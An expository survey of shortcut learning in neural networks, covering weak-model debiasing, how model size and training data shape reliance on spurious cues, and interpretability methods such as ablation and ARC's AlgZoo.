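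Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) found in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* that when they trained a smaller model separately and froze it, the larger model always did poorly, sometimes almost as badly as random guessing. They concluded that their smaller models had learned much more than the bias. These models had up to half as many parameters as the larger ones, whereas TinyBERT has about 4% as many as BERT-base.

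One method trains a smaller and a larger model together, with a small extra loss that encourages the smaller one to learn simple patterns. It also discourages the models from using the same evidence. Suppose a cue favours one of two equally likely answers by 9 to 1. If both models use it, their combined odds are 81 to 1, which is overconfident and raises the loss. Training can correct this by making one of the models stop using the cue.

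This method raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 61.0% to 64.4% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by one point. Most of the gain remained without the constraint against sharing evidence, but that constraint mattered more on a visual question-answering dataset.

### Biased models that are not small

A full-size model with limited training can also be a useful detector of bias. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes, then used it in place of the small model. With the product of experts, the main model scored 80.7% on MNLI and 68.5% on HANS, almost the same as with TinyBERT.

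Ten of these briefly trained models were each given different training examples to see how much the choice affected the results. Their accuracy on MNLI ranged from 61% to 65%. They scored 79% to 85% on items that a simple overlap-based model gets right, but 56% to 59% on the rest. One further run failed to learn anything.

TinyBERT's reliance on cues doesn't prove that it lacked the capacity for the task, because a model with 110 million parameters behaves similarly after training on little data. Even after training on all the data, the larger model fails on most of the misleading pairs in HANS.

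Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, made a network biased by changing its loss. They trained two networks of the same kind side by side on images. The loss for the biased one multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer and q is a constant between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network therefore concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The other network gives each example the weight

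biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + own loss),

so it concentrates on examples that the biased network finds hard.

In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in 99.5% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 35.3% accuracy on images where colour and digit were unrelated, and the two-network method gave 63.4%.

Nam and colleagues also found that a correlation harms performance only if the cue is easier to learn than the task. When colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on balanced images, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, even though the digit predicted the colour just as reliably.

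In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021), the biased model comes from the main model's early layers, so it needs no separate network.

### Using weak models to find unknown biases

Researchers still use small models in this way. *DBR* (2025) describes a deliberately simple network that reads only a few words of each text and estimates how much each training example relies on shortcuts. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use TinyBERT's errors to pick out examples that go against the cues. During training, they blend the main model's internal representation of an example TinyBERT got right with its representation of an example that has the same label but that TinyBERT got wrong.

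They compared this with Sanh and colleagues' method on MNLI, FEVER and a dataset of question pairs. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks and over a separate collection of texts from new sources.

| Training | Ordinary test sets | Test sets where cues mislead | Texts from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 | 50.7 | 69.3 |
| Product of experts with a small model | 85.9 | 62.4 | 69.5 |
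| Blended representations | 87.4 | 67.1 | 72.4 |

The older method greatly improved accuracy on examples where known cues mislead but hardly helped on texts from new sources. Korakakis and colleagues also criticize such methods for needing extra computation and tuning, and cite evidence that the methods mainly change a model's final layer rather than its internal representations.

Someone still has to read a small model's errors and find the pattern to identify the bias. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a random forest, a simple model whose reliance on each input feature can be measured. They applied it to VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of rooms, without giving it the videos. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object.

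They also trained a text-only language model on four-fifths of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had answered every question. Its score rose from 24.7% before training to 42.7%. This model isn't small, with 7 billion parameters, but it couldn't do the intended task because it never saw the videos. Its result is therefore easier to interpret than TinyBERT's, whose score may include some real inference.

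Finding a cue in a dataset doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible cues in MNLI as short computer programs, then kept ten that predicted the answer reliably, including word overlap and negation. To test each cue, they edited sentences to remove it without changing the right answer and measured how the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa shifted. BERT relied on nine of the cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the cue that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its associated answer by ten.

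They then used these cues to build a biased model for a product of experts, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. An edit can change more than the cue, so the measured effects are approximate. The method also misses cues that a short program can't detect, such as a writer's style.

Far larger models can now solve such problems without the cues, but they still benefit from them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on new sentence pairs that none of them could have seen in training. Some pairs followed MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs without those cues.

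When the researchers deleted every noun, the seven models they tested kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, but only 37% to 57% on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never", the models did better on the pairs without cues.

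## When extra capacity removes a shortcut and when it does not

If a model relies on a shortcut because it is too small, a larger model trained on the same data should rely on it less. BERT-base relied less on word overlap than TinyBERT did, but the transformers that failed on graph connectivity still failed with more layers. Other comparisons are also mixed, and in some the larger model relies on the shortcut more.

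### Common tasks crowd out rare ones

A shortcut often survives training because the examples it fails on are rare. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out how a model's size affects what it learns about rare tasks, though they did not study shortcuts.

Their network learns 32 tasks at once, some much more common than others. It compresses the input to N numbers, and each task has its own linear readout from those numbers. Each task depends on several features of the input. A feature's strength is how much the task's loss falls if the network keeps that feature. The tasks share the same N numbers, so the network can keep only N features in total.

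Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength. For example, suppose one task makes up 92% of the training data and another 8%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The utilities are as follows.

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Fourth feature |
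|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task (92%) | 0.920 | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.058 |
| Rare task (8%) | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

With N = 3, the network keeps three features of the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. With N = 4, it also keeps the rare task's first feature. Raising the rare task's share of the data to 16% makes the network keep that feature even at N = 3, because the feature's utility rises to 0.16 while the utility of the common task's third feature falls to 0.093. The smaller network is therefore underpowered for the mixture of tasks, although it has room for the rare task's three strongest features and could learn much of that task if trained on it alone.

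Trained networks followed this rule closely. Training them ten times longer did not lower the loss further, so the narrow networks were not simply undertrained.

To see how narrow networks lose rare tasks, Huang and colleagues repeatedly withheld a rare task for many steps and then presented it in one large batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it once training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept most of what they learned and built on it at the next batch. Training on common tasks changes the shared weights only to the extent that the network hasn't learned those tasks yet. A wide network soon learns them almost completely, so further training on them stops overwriting the rare task.

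The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of an artificial task. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens by a hidden ordering. Larger models could learn the tasks from less frequent examples, and they also did better on examples held out from training. In a 20-million-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, while in a 1-billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular to it. This measurement covers only selected neurons in the first layer.

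### Pruned and distilled models

Compressing a trained model is another way to vary its size. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared BERT-base with smaller versions of it. Some were pruned, which removes a model's smallest weights during training on the task, and others were distilled, which trains a model to imitate a larger one. They also included two ordinary six-layer models for comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNLI and on HANS, where relying on word overlap gives about 50%.

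| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 87 | 84.4 | 55.5 |
| 40% pruned | 65 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| 60% pruned | 44 | 83.4 | 52.8 |
| 70% pruned | 33 | 81.8 | 52.2 |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

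Pruning 60% of BERT-base's weights lowered its accuracy by less than one point on MNLI but by seven points on HANS, which removed most of its lead over chance on HANS. Increasing pruning from 40% to 85% of the weights also widened the accuracy gap between MNLI's easy items and the hard ones that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, from 16.1 to 22.7 points.

Du and colleagues conclude that distillation itself makes models less robust, because the distilled models lost slightly more accuracy, relative to their ordinary scores, on out-of-distribution tests than the other six-layer models did. But the difference is small, and all four models score between 51% and 53% on HANS. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the HANS scores either. The model with 40% of its weights pruned has about as many parameters as these four but scores 54.7%, perhaps because it still has all twelve layers.

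Every model trained for five passes over the data. Du and colleagues mention that longer training can improve out-of-distribution accuracy, so some of the smaller models may have been undertrained.

### When the data never separate the rules

The fake-news study, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that DistilBERT did worse than a smaller model, a linear classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs. All the true articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets. Both models were trained on the same articles, without topic labels, duplicates or the agency's name.

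Removing those obvious clues made little difference, because the two groups of articles also differ in style. Reuters articles often contain words like "said" and weekday names, while the fake ones mention videos and image credits. When the researcher deleted the 1,000 most informative words, a linear model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

In the main comparison, the models were trained on some topics and tested on others. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above true ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

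| | Same topics | New topics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.052 |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.129 |

DistilBERT lost about 2.5 times as much performance as the linear classifier and did worse on new topics in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. It also labelled almost every article on the new topics as fake, although its F1 score on validation articles from the training topics was 0.9995.

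The study argues that no loss that depends only on the model's answers can favour judging truth over recognising publishers on this collection, because no publisher in it has both true and fake articles. A larger model can learn the publisher rule more precisely, but switching to judging truth would not lower its loss. A designer could add a penalty that favours one rule, but would have to know which rule to penalise.

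The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument. The true articles on new topics still came from Reuters, so a model that recognised only Reuters' style should have kept most of its score. DistilBERT probably relied partly on topic. DistilBERT also differs from the linear classifier in more than size, since it was pretrained and its input included punctuation.

Neither model learned to judge truth in general. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political claims, both were little better than chance at ranking true claims above false ones, and both were less accurate than always answering "true". LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which may explain some of the failure.

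Accidental patterns in training data can affect much larger models too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They traced similar failures in the open model Tülu 3 to such patterns but could not inspect the data behind the commercial models.

### When larger models rely more on the shortcut

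Larger models can also rely on a shortcut more even when the data include examples that distinguish it from the intended rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied two image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

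They measured the error rate in the worst group, such as waterbirds over land. During training, they weighted the examples so that all four combinations of label and background (or gender, in CelebA) counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the widest networks exceeded 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

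A model this large can use any rule and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions, because memorising an example requires larger weights and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.

In their simulation, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for 10% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 300 exceptions. The intended features are noisy, and even the best rule based on them gets about 16% wrong, or roughly 480, so the shortcut needs less memorisation. If the shortcut were wrong for half the examples, it would have 1,500 exceptions, and the intended features would be the better choice. In the simulations with balanced groups, larger models did have lower worst-group error.

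Weighting the rare groups more heavily doesn't change this for a model that fits every example, because the number of exceptions stays the same. It does help a small model that cannot memorise all the exceptions, because errors on the rare groups then add more to the loss.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. This left only 3.4% of CelebA, but a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full dataset. The two networks had almost the same average error.

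In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without weighting the groups, and found that larger models never had meaningfully higher worst-group error. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA or for models trained from scratch. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that models of every size did poorly on the worst group without weighting. *AGRO* (2022) reports that on MNLI, larger models and better pretraining raised average and worst-group accuracy but did not narrow the gap between them.

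Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, offer a partial explanation for why adding parameters may not help. They studied a model that passes its inputs through a fixed layer of random nonlinear units and trains only the output weights. They prove that, with many more units than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a penalty on large weights, even if the designer adds no penalty. The size of this built-in penalty is

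c × (number of inputs / number of training examples),

where c depends on the nonlinear function. A penalty of this kind makes the model spread its weight over correlated inputs, including spurious ones. The number of units does not appear in the formula, so adding more leaves the penalty unchanged, while adding training examples reduces it.

### Sharing weights between layers

Two models of the same depth can also learn different rules depending on whether their layers share weights. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while the related model ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared the two on chains of simple equations.

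In the simplest version of the task, the model is given equations such as a = +1, b = −a, c = +b and d = −c in shuffled order and has to work out whether each variable is +1 or −1. Redman and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of up to six. Both learned to solve the fourth variable, but on the fifth and sixth BERT's accuracy was around 50%, which is chance, while ALBERT did much better.

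To find out why, Redman and colleagues trained smaller versions with six layers and one attention head per layer, and looked at which parts of the input each position drew on. In ALBERT, each equation drew mostly on the previous one in the chain, as it would in a loop that solves one equation at a time. In BERT's later layers, every equation drew mostly on the same token in the first equation, which they interpret as a shortcut. They caution that nobody has yet shown that ALBERT uses this attention pattern to compute the answer.

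BERT did not fail because it lacked capacity. It can represent the loop, since a BERT model with identical weights in every layer could reproduce an ALBERT model of the same depth. Having too many parameters doesn't seem to be the reason either, because in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, a narrower BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT did no better than chance even on chains of the training length.

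ALBERT needed at least four layers to solve the fourth variable and six to do well on the fifth. BERT could solve the fourth variable with only two layers, but adding more did not reliably help it solve longer chains.

BERT's shortcut was also hard to remove once learned. Redman and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT on part of a larger task and then gradually added the rest. ALBERT ended up about as accurate as when it trained on the whole task from the start, but BERT did not.

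### Too little task data

A model can also look too small because it has seen too few examples of the task. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. One shortcut is to choose the country mentioned more often in the training text, which works fairly well because large countries tend to be mentioned more. Another is to always choose the country in the same position in the question.

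The models had 163 million parameters and were trained on 1.1 billion tokens of text, with between 0% and 1% of it replaced by correct comparisons. Tests at regular intervals during training measured how well frequency, position and the true answer each predicted a model's choices.

| Share of comparisons in the data | What the model relied on as training progressed |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
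| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the correct comparison |
| 1% | Frequency, then the correct comparison |

The frequency phase peaked after about 200 training steps regardless of the number of comparisons. It was much weaker when the ordinary text mentioned all countries about equally often. Even late in training, models trained on natural text were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

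The model learns the comparison when the share is 0.1%. At 0.01%, the same model relies on position instead and looks too small for the task. It may have memorised some of the answers at 0.1%, because the added comparisons used the same countries and wording as the test.

Chan and colleagues also tested four OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to rely on anything but position, while those with 13 billion and 32 billion eventually learned to compare countries. The researchers conclude that the smaller two lacked the capacity to do so. However, a model with 163 million parameters had learned the same comparison from data where it was more concentrated, so the smaller OLMo-2 models could probably represent it. More likely, comparisons were too rare in their training text to compete with everything else the models had to learn,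 as in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Varying size and data separately

To find out whether a model relies on a shortcut because it is too small, researchers can train models of different sizes on the same data and models of the same size on different data. In both cases they should measure accuracy on a conflict set, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because a larger model may score higher on ordinary test data just by learning the shortcut better.

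Researchers can vary the data by adding examples on which the shortcut fails or by increasing the share of examples of the task. They should not remove valid inputs that are too hard for the model. Filtering out long paths helped the small connectivity models learn the right method, but it did not let them handle longer paths. Researchers should also train each model from scratch, since a shortcut learned earlier can persist, as it did in BERT.

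| Larger model, same data | Same model, better data | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Does not improve | The original model is too small for the task. |
| Does not improve | Improves | The original data did not favour the intended rule enough. |
| Improves | Improves | The model can learn the task, but other parts of the data compete for its capacity. |
| Does not improve | Does not improve | The architecture, the loss or the training method is at fault, or the changes were too small. |

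The XOR networks illustrate the first two results. The single threshold unit needed a hidden layer, while the larger network needed the input (1,1) in its training data. Comparing countries illustrates the third, since larger models and more comparisons both helped.

If the larger model does worse, it may be memorising the exceptions to the shortcut, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Balancing the groups by discarding examples is then worth trying before reducing the model's size.

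Training time can also confuse the results, because small models may just learn more slowly. Huang and colleagues separate slow learning from a real lack of size with a standard formula for a language model's loss,

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but A/N^α remains. If the small model's loss would still be higher than the larger model's actual loss, more data of the same kind cannot close the gap. Otherwise, the small model is only undertrained. The formula describes average loss over all the data, so it can't settle the question for a single task, and it may not hold far outside the range of sizes that researchers have measured.

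A lack of improvement with better data is also weak evidence that a model is too small if only a narrow range of data was tested. If Chan and colleagues had stopped at 0.01% comparisons, their model would have seemed too small for a task it learned at 0.1%.

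## Finding the shortcut inside the model

A test reveals a shortcut only if it includes inputs on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they already suspected that models relied on word overlap. Inspecting a trained model can suggest what to test before anyone has such a suspicion. This is one use of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by working out what its weights and activations compute. (Activations are the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer.)

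Inspecting a model is most useful for finding failures that random testing would miss. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. Some sorted random lists perfectly but could not sort 16 consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in shuffled order. If the numbers go up to 128, only about one random list in 8 × 10^17 is consecutive, and each model saw about 250 million lists in training.

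### Plotting the embeddings

If a model represents each input by two coordinates, a researcher can plot the inputs and look for a pattern. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, did this for a small network that adds two numbers modulo 17, which gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 17. The network looks up a two-dimensional vector for each number, adds the two vectors and passes the result through 32 ReLU neurons. It trained on 80% of the 153 possible pairs.

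The 17 points often formed a circle or a regular grid. Both arrangements help the later layers, because pairs with the same answer end up close together or on the same line. In other runs, the grid had some points out of place. Networks with a circle averaged 60% to 77% accuracy on the held-out pairs, depending on the training settings, and those without one averaged 18% to 52%. Among those without a circle, accuracy tended to fall as the number of imperfections in the grid rose (correlations of −0.64 to −0.92). A misplaced point also suggests which sums to test first.

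These networks had enough capacity to learn the task. Suppose the vector for each number a is (a, 0). Adding the vectors for a and b gives (a + b, 0), where a + b has 33 possible values, from 0 to 32. Neurons that compute ReLU(a + b − k) for k from 0 to 31, together with a constant, can produce any list of 33 values, so they can give each of the 17 answers the right score for every sum. The low accuracy came from training on a limited set of pairs.

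A plot can also show that a model uses an input it should ignore. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained transformers with two-dimensional embeddings to add the first five of twelve numbers modulo 2 or 3. When every number is 0 or 1, the ideal model sorts all sequences into six clusters, one for each possible count of ones among the first five. Some trained models had more than six clusters, and in one of them the irrelevant sixth number affected the positions of the plotted points. Changing only that number is the obvious way to test whether the model uses it.

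But the plot doesn't prove that the model will fail this test, since later layers can give several clusters the same answer. In other models, attention went partly to irrelevant positions, but the next step cancelled the effect. A researcher who looked only at the attention would have predicted errors that did not happen.

### Simplified views of larger models

Most models have too many dimensions to plot, so researchers often apply the singular value decomposition to a sample of activations and keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most. This can hide directions that matter mainly for unfamiliar inputs.

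In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, and the second attention layer finds it. The researchers replaced the vectors in that layer with simplified versions and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's.

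On strings with familiar structures, the simplified model needed only four dimensions to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight dimensions, the simplified model also failed in some cases at nesting depths of 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. The strongest directions mostly encoded coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and the simplification removed the directions that encoded finer distinctions.

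Someone who studied only the simplified model could therefore wrongly conclude that the original had learned a shortcut. The opposite mistake is also possible. When Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

They found a similar problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. In one model, they simplified a single attention head that appears to copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated words that the original predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it 75% of the time in Java but only 61% in an unfamiliar programming language.

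Running the simplified model on out-of-distribution inputs is a direct way to check for this. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might also help, but it could still drop a low-variance direction that matters a lot.

### Comparing weights with candidate rules

Another approach is to work out what weights the model would have if it followed a particular rule, then measure how well the real weights match. Ye and colleagues used this method to measure the heuristic channel in their graph models, and Bhagat and colleagues used it to trace a low loss to the mixing matrix.

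The method has also revealed failures within the training distribution of attention-only transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. These models learned to predict 24-letter sequences, each made of a random six-letter block that appears four times in a row. A perfect model would predict every letter after the first block correctly.

One part of such a model goes directly from the current letter to the prediction of the next, without using attention. It amounts to a matrix of how much each letter raises or lowers the score of each possible next letter. The sum of the matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values summarizes how letters affect their own scores. If this ratio is close to 1, the current letter tends to raise its own score, and if it is close to −1, the letter tends to lower it.

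The result was very close to −1 in all three models studied, so this part made them less likely to predict the same letter twice in a row. That is usually right, because a random letter matches the one before it only once in 26 times, but it is wrong for blocks like AABBCC. These are valid training examples, though only about one block in 17,576 has this form.

This analysis of the weights led to a test on sequences with doubled letters, and the models did badly on it. The loss of a two-layer model rose from 1.40 to 2.31. For a one-layer model with "smeared keys", which let attention use information from the previous position, it rose from 1.24 to 2.31.

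The weights also suggested that the two models would behave differently outside the training distribution. The one-layer model seemed to copy the letter five places before the current one, while the two-layer model seemed to look for the earliest matching place. To test this, the researcher gave both models sequences that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations.

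| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| First block, repeated twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block, repeated twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

As predicted, the one-layer model favoured the second block and the two-layer model favoured the first. Their losses on ordinary sequences had been similar.

A single number for one part of a model can mislead, because other parts may cancel that part's effect. Here the tests confirmed the prediction, but the researcher's description of the two-layer model's full algorithm was little more than a guess. It is also unclear whether these models were underpowered, because nobody has worked out the best loss they could reach.

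### Freezing and removing parts

Ablation means removing part of a trained model, or freezing it at a fixed value, to see how the output changes. The result can mislead, as a public challenge shows. In 2023, Stephen Casper released a one-layer transformer trained on a secret rule and asked other researchers to recover the rule. The rule labels every pair of numbers (x, y) from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, so the labels form a picture with one row for each x. Casper held about half of the pairs out of training.

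The network labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn froze its attention by setting every head's attention weights to their average over all pairs. With attention frozen, the network still labelled 92.7% correctly, so they focused on the network's other parts.

With attention frozen, the network adds a vector for x to a vector for y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two directions in this sum nearly determined the label. The network outputs 1 if the sum is far enough along both directions, and its neurons mostly compute this AND condition. Four lists of 114 numbers, which give the effect of x and of y on each direction, were enough to reproduce 91.5% of the full network's labels. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture rather than learning a formula.

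The secret rule adds and subtracts points, for example adding three if x² is less than 200√y, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. One term is the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8, so neighbouring rows can look completely different.

A later analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, offers another explanation. In each row of the picture, the label either stays the same or switches once or twice. For example, the row for x = 30 is 0 up to y = 20 and 1 from there on. The network could therefore learn each row's pattern and roughly where the label switches. To see whether attention played a part, the analyst froze all the heads except one or two.

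| Heads left working | Agreement with the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |
| Any other single head | 92.9% to 93.3% |

Two of the eight heads are therefore useful, probably because they pass on information about y. Freezing attention had raised the error rate about fivefold, from 1.4% to 7.3%, so attention matters more than the 92.7% score had suggested.

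Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had also checked their explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The network's performance stayed at about 94%. According to the later analysis, if the first explanation is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch it. But the check covered only the steps after attention, so it could not test the claim that attention was mostly noise. Both explanations may also be partly right, since one describes directions in the activations and the other describes neurons and rows.

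They agree that the network did not learn the formula, and they suggest looking for its errors near the places where a row switches. The network makes no errors in rows with a single label and tends to make more in rows that switch twice.

Ablation gave a much clearer result for the sorting transformers, which have two attention layers. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from many models that differed only in their random starting weights. Some models, which they call single-stage, still sorted whole lists perfectly, while others, which they call two-stage, got almost none right.

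All of these models sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly. On longer lists, the two-stage models remained almost perfect, but the single-stage models failed because of the same weakness that makes them fail on consecutive numbers, which are more common in longer lists. In a random list of K numbers chosen from 1 to N, the probability that a number's successor in the sorted list is exactly one larger is K/N. With N = 128, this is 12.5% for a list of 16, 50% for a list of 64, and 100% for a list of all 128 numbers.

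In two-stage models, the first attention layer tends to handle mostly small gaps, and the second handles larger ones. The first layer also seems to pass on a rough upper limit for the next number, so the second has fewer numbers to search.

The overall ablation score doesn't show this division. Removing the second layer reduces two-stage models' scores on whole lists to about zero, but many of these models still get the next number right every time the gap is 1. Breaking down the results by input type shows what the removed part did.

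The ablation also doesn't show which kind of model is better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

None of these failures came from too little capacity. One attention layer is enough for either task if the embeddings are wide enough, and two-stage models with the same architecture could sort the longer lists. Less capacity even helped in one experiment with numbers up to 256, where every model with 32 embedding dimensions learned the two-stage method and none with 80 did. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger also helped, raising the share of models that became two-stage from 26% to 100%.

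### Building the weights by hand

If an explanation is complete enough, a researcher should be able to write down weights that follow it and get a working model. In the second analysis of Casper's challenge, weights written this way for a similar transformer reproduced the secret rule perfectly.

A set of working weights proves that a given model has the capacity for a given task, whereas the argument about the sign of w₁ proved that a threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Casper's network was therefore probably not underpowered, and its errors more likely came from how it was trained.

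The hand-built transformer is weaker evidence about how the trained network works, because different weights can compute the same function. It used a somewhat different set of neurons from the trained network and still gave the right labels. Its author acknowledges that a plausible algorithm could reproduce every label without being the one the network learned.

### Predicting accuracy from the explanation

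The Alignment Research Center proposes a stricter standard in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny models for testing explanations. An explanation should predict how often the model is right based on the model's structure, without running it on random examples and counting the errors.

The OR rule explains the threshold unit well by this standard, because we can calculate the unit's accuracy from the rule and the probabilities of the four inputs.

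An earlier post, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), explains the difference between the two kinds of estimate. Suppose someone tries a hundred inputs and the model outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone estimating from the model's structure can't assume that the other inputs are similar, so they have to find the reason for the pattern.

Finding the shortcut inside the model could reveal failures too rare to find by sampling. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, it happens about once in 10^18 inputs. Measuring that rate by sampling would take around 10^18 examples, but someone who knows the structure can measure the three probabilities separately with about three million. The shuffled consecutive numbers are a similarly rare failure.

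ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of unexplained coincidence that remain, including any in the explanation itself. ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used in selecting the model.

The AlgZoo models that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a list of d activations, h, by the formula

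h ← ReLU(Ah + bx),

where x is the new number and A and b are learned weights. A final matrix C turns h into one score per position. With n numbers in the list, the model has d² + d + nd parameters.

The smallest model, with d = 2 and n = 2, has 10 parameters and errs on about one input in 13,000. Its task is to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between the model's two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between regions of the input plane. In four of the six regions, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the answer is always right only if a₀ = a₁, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers and gives an estimated error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured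 rate.

The explanation also led ARC to a version of the model with simple weights and perfect accuracy. After this model reads both numbers, its two activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting each from the other gives scores of x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the model always picks the smaller number.

The next model has four activations and 32 parameters, and takes three numbers as input. It is 98.5% accurate, while a hand-built version scores 99.99%. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to produce an estimate about as efficient as sampling, and believes it more or less understands the model.

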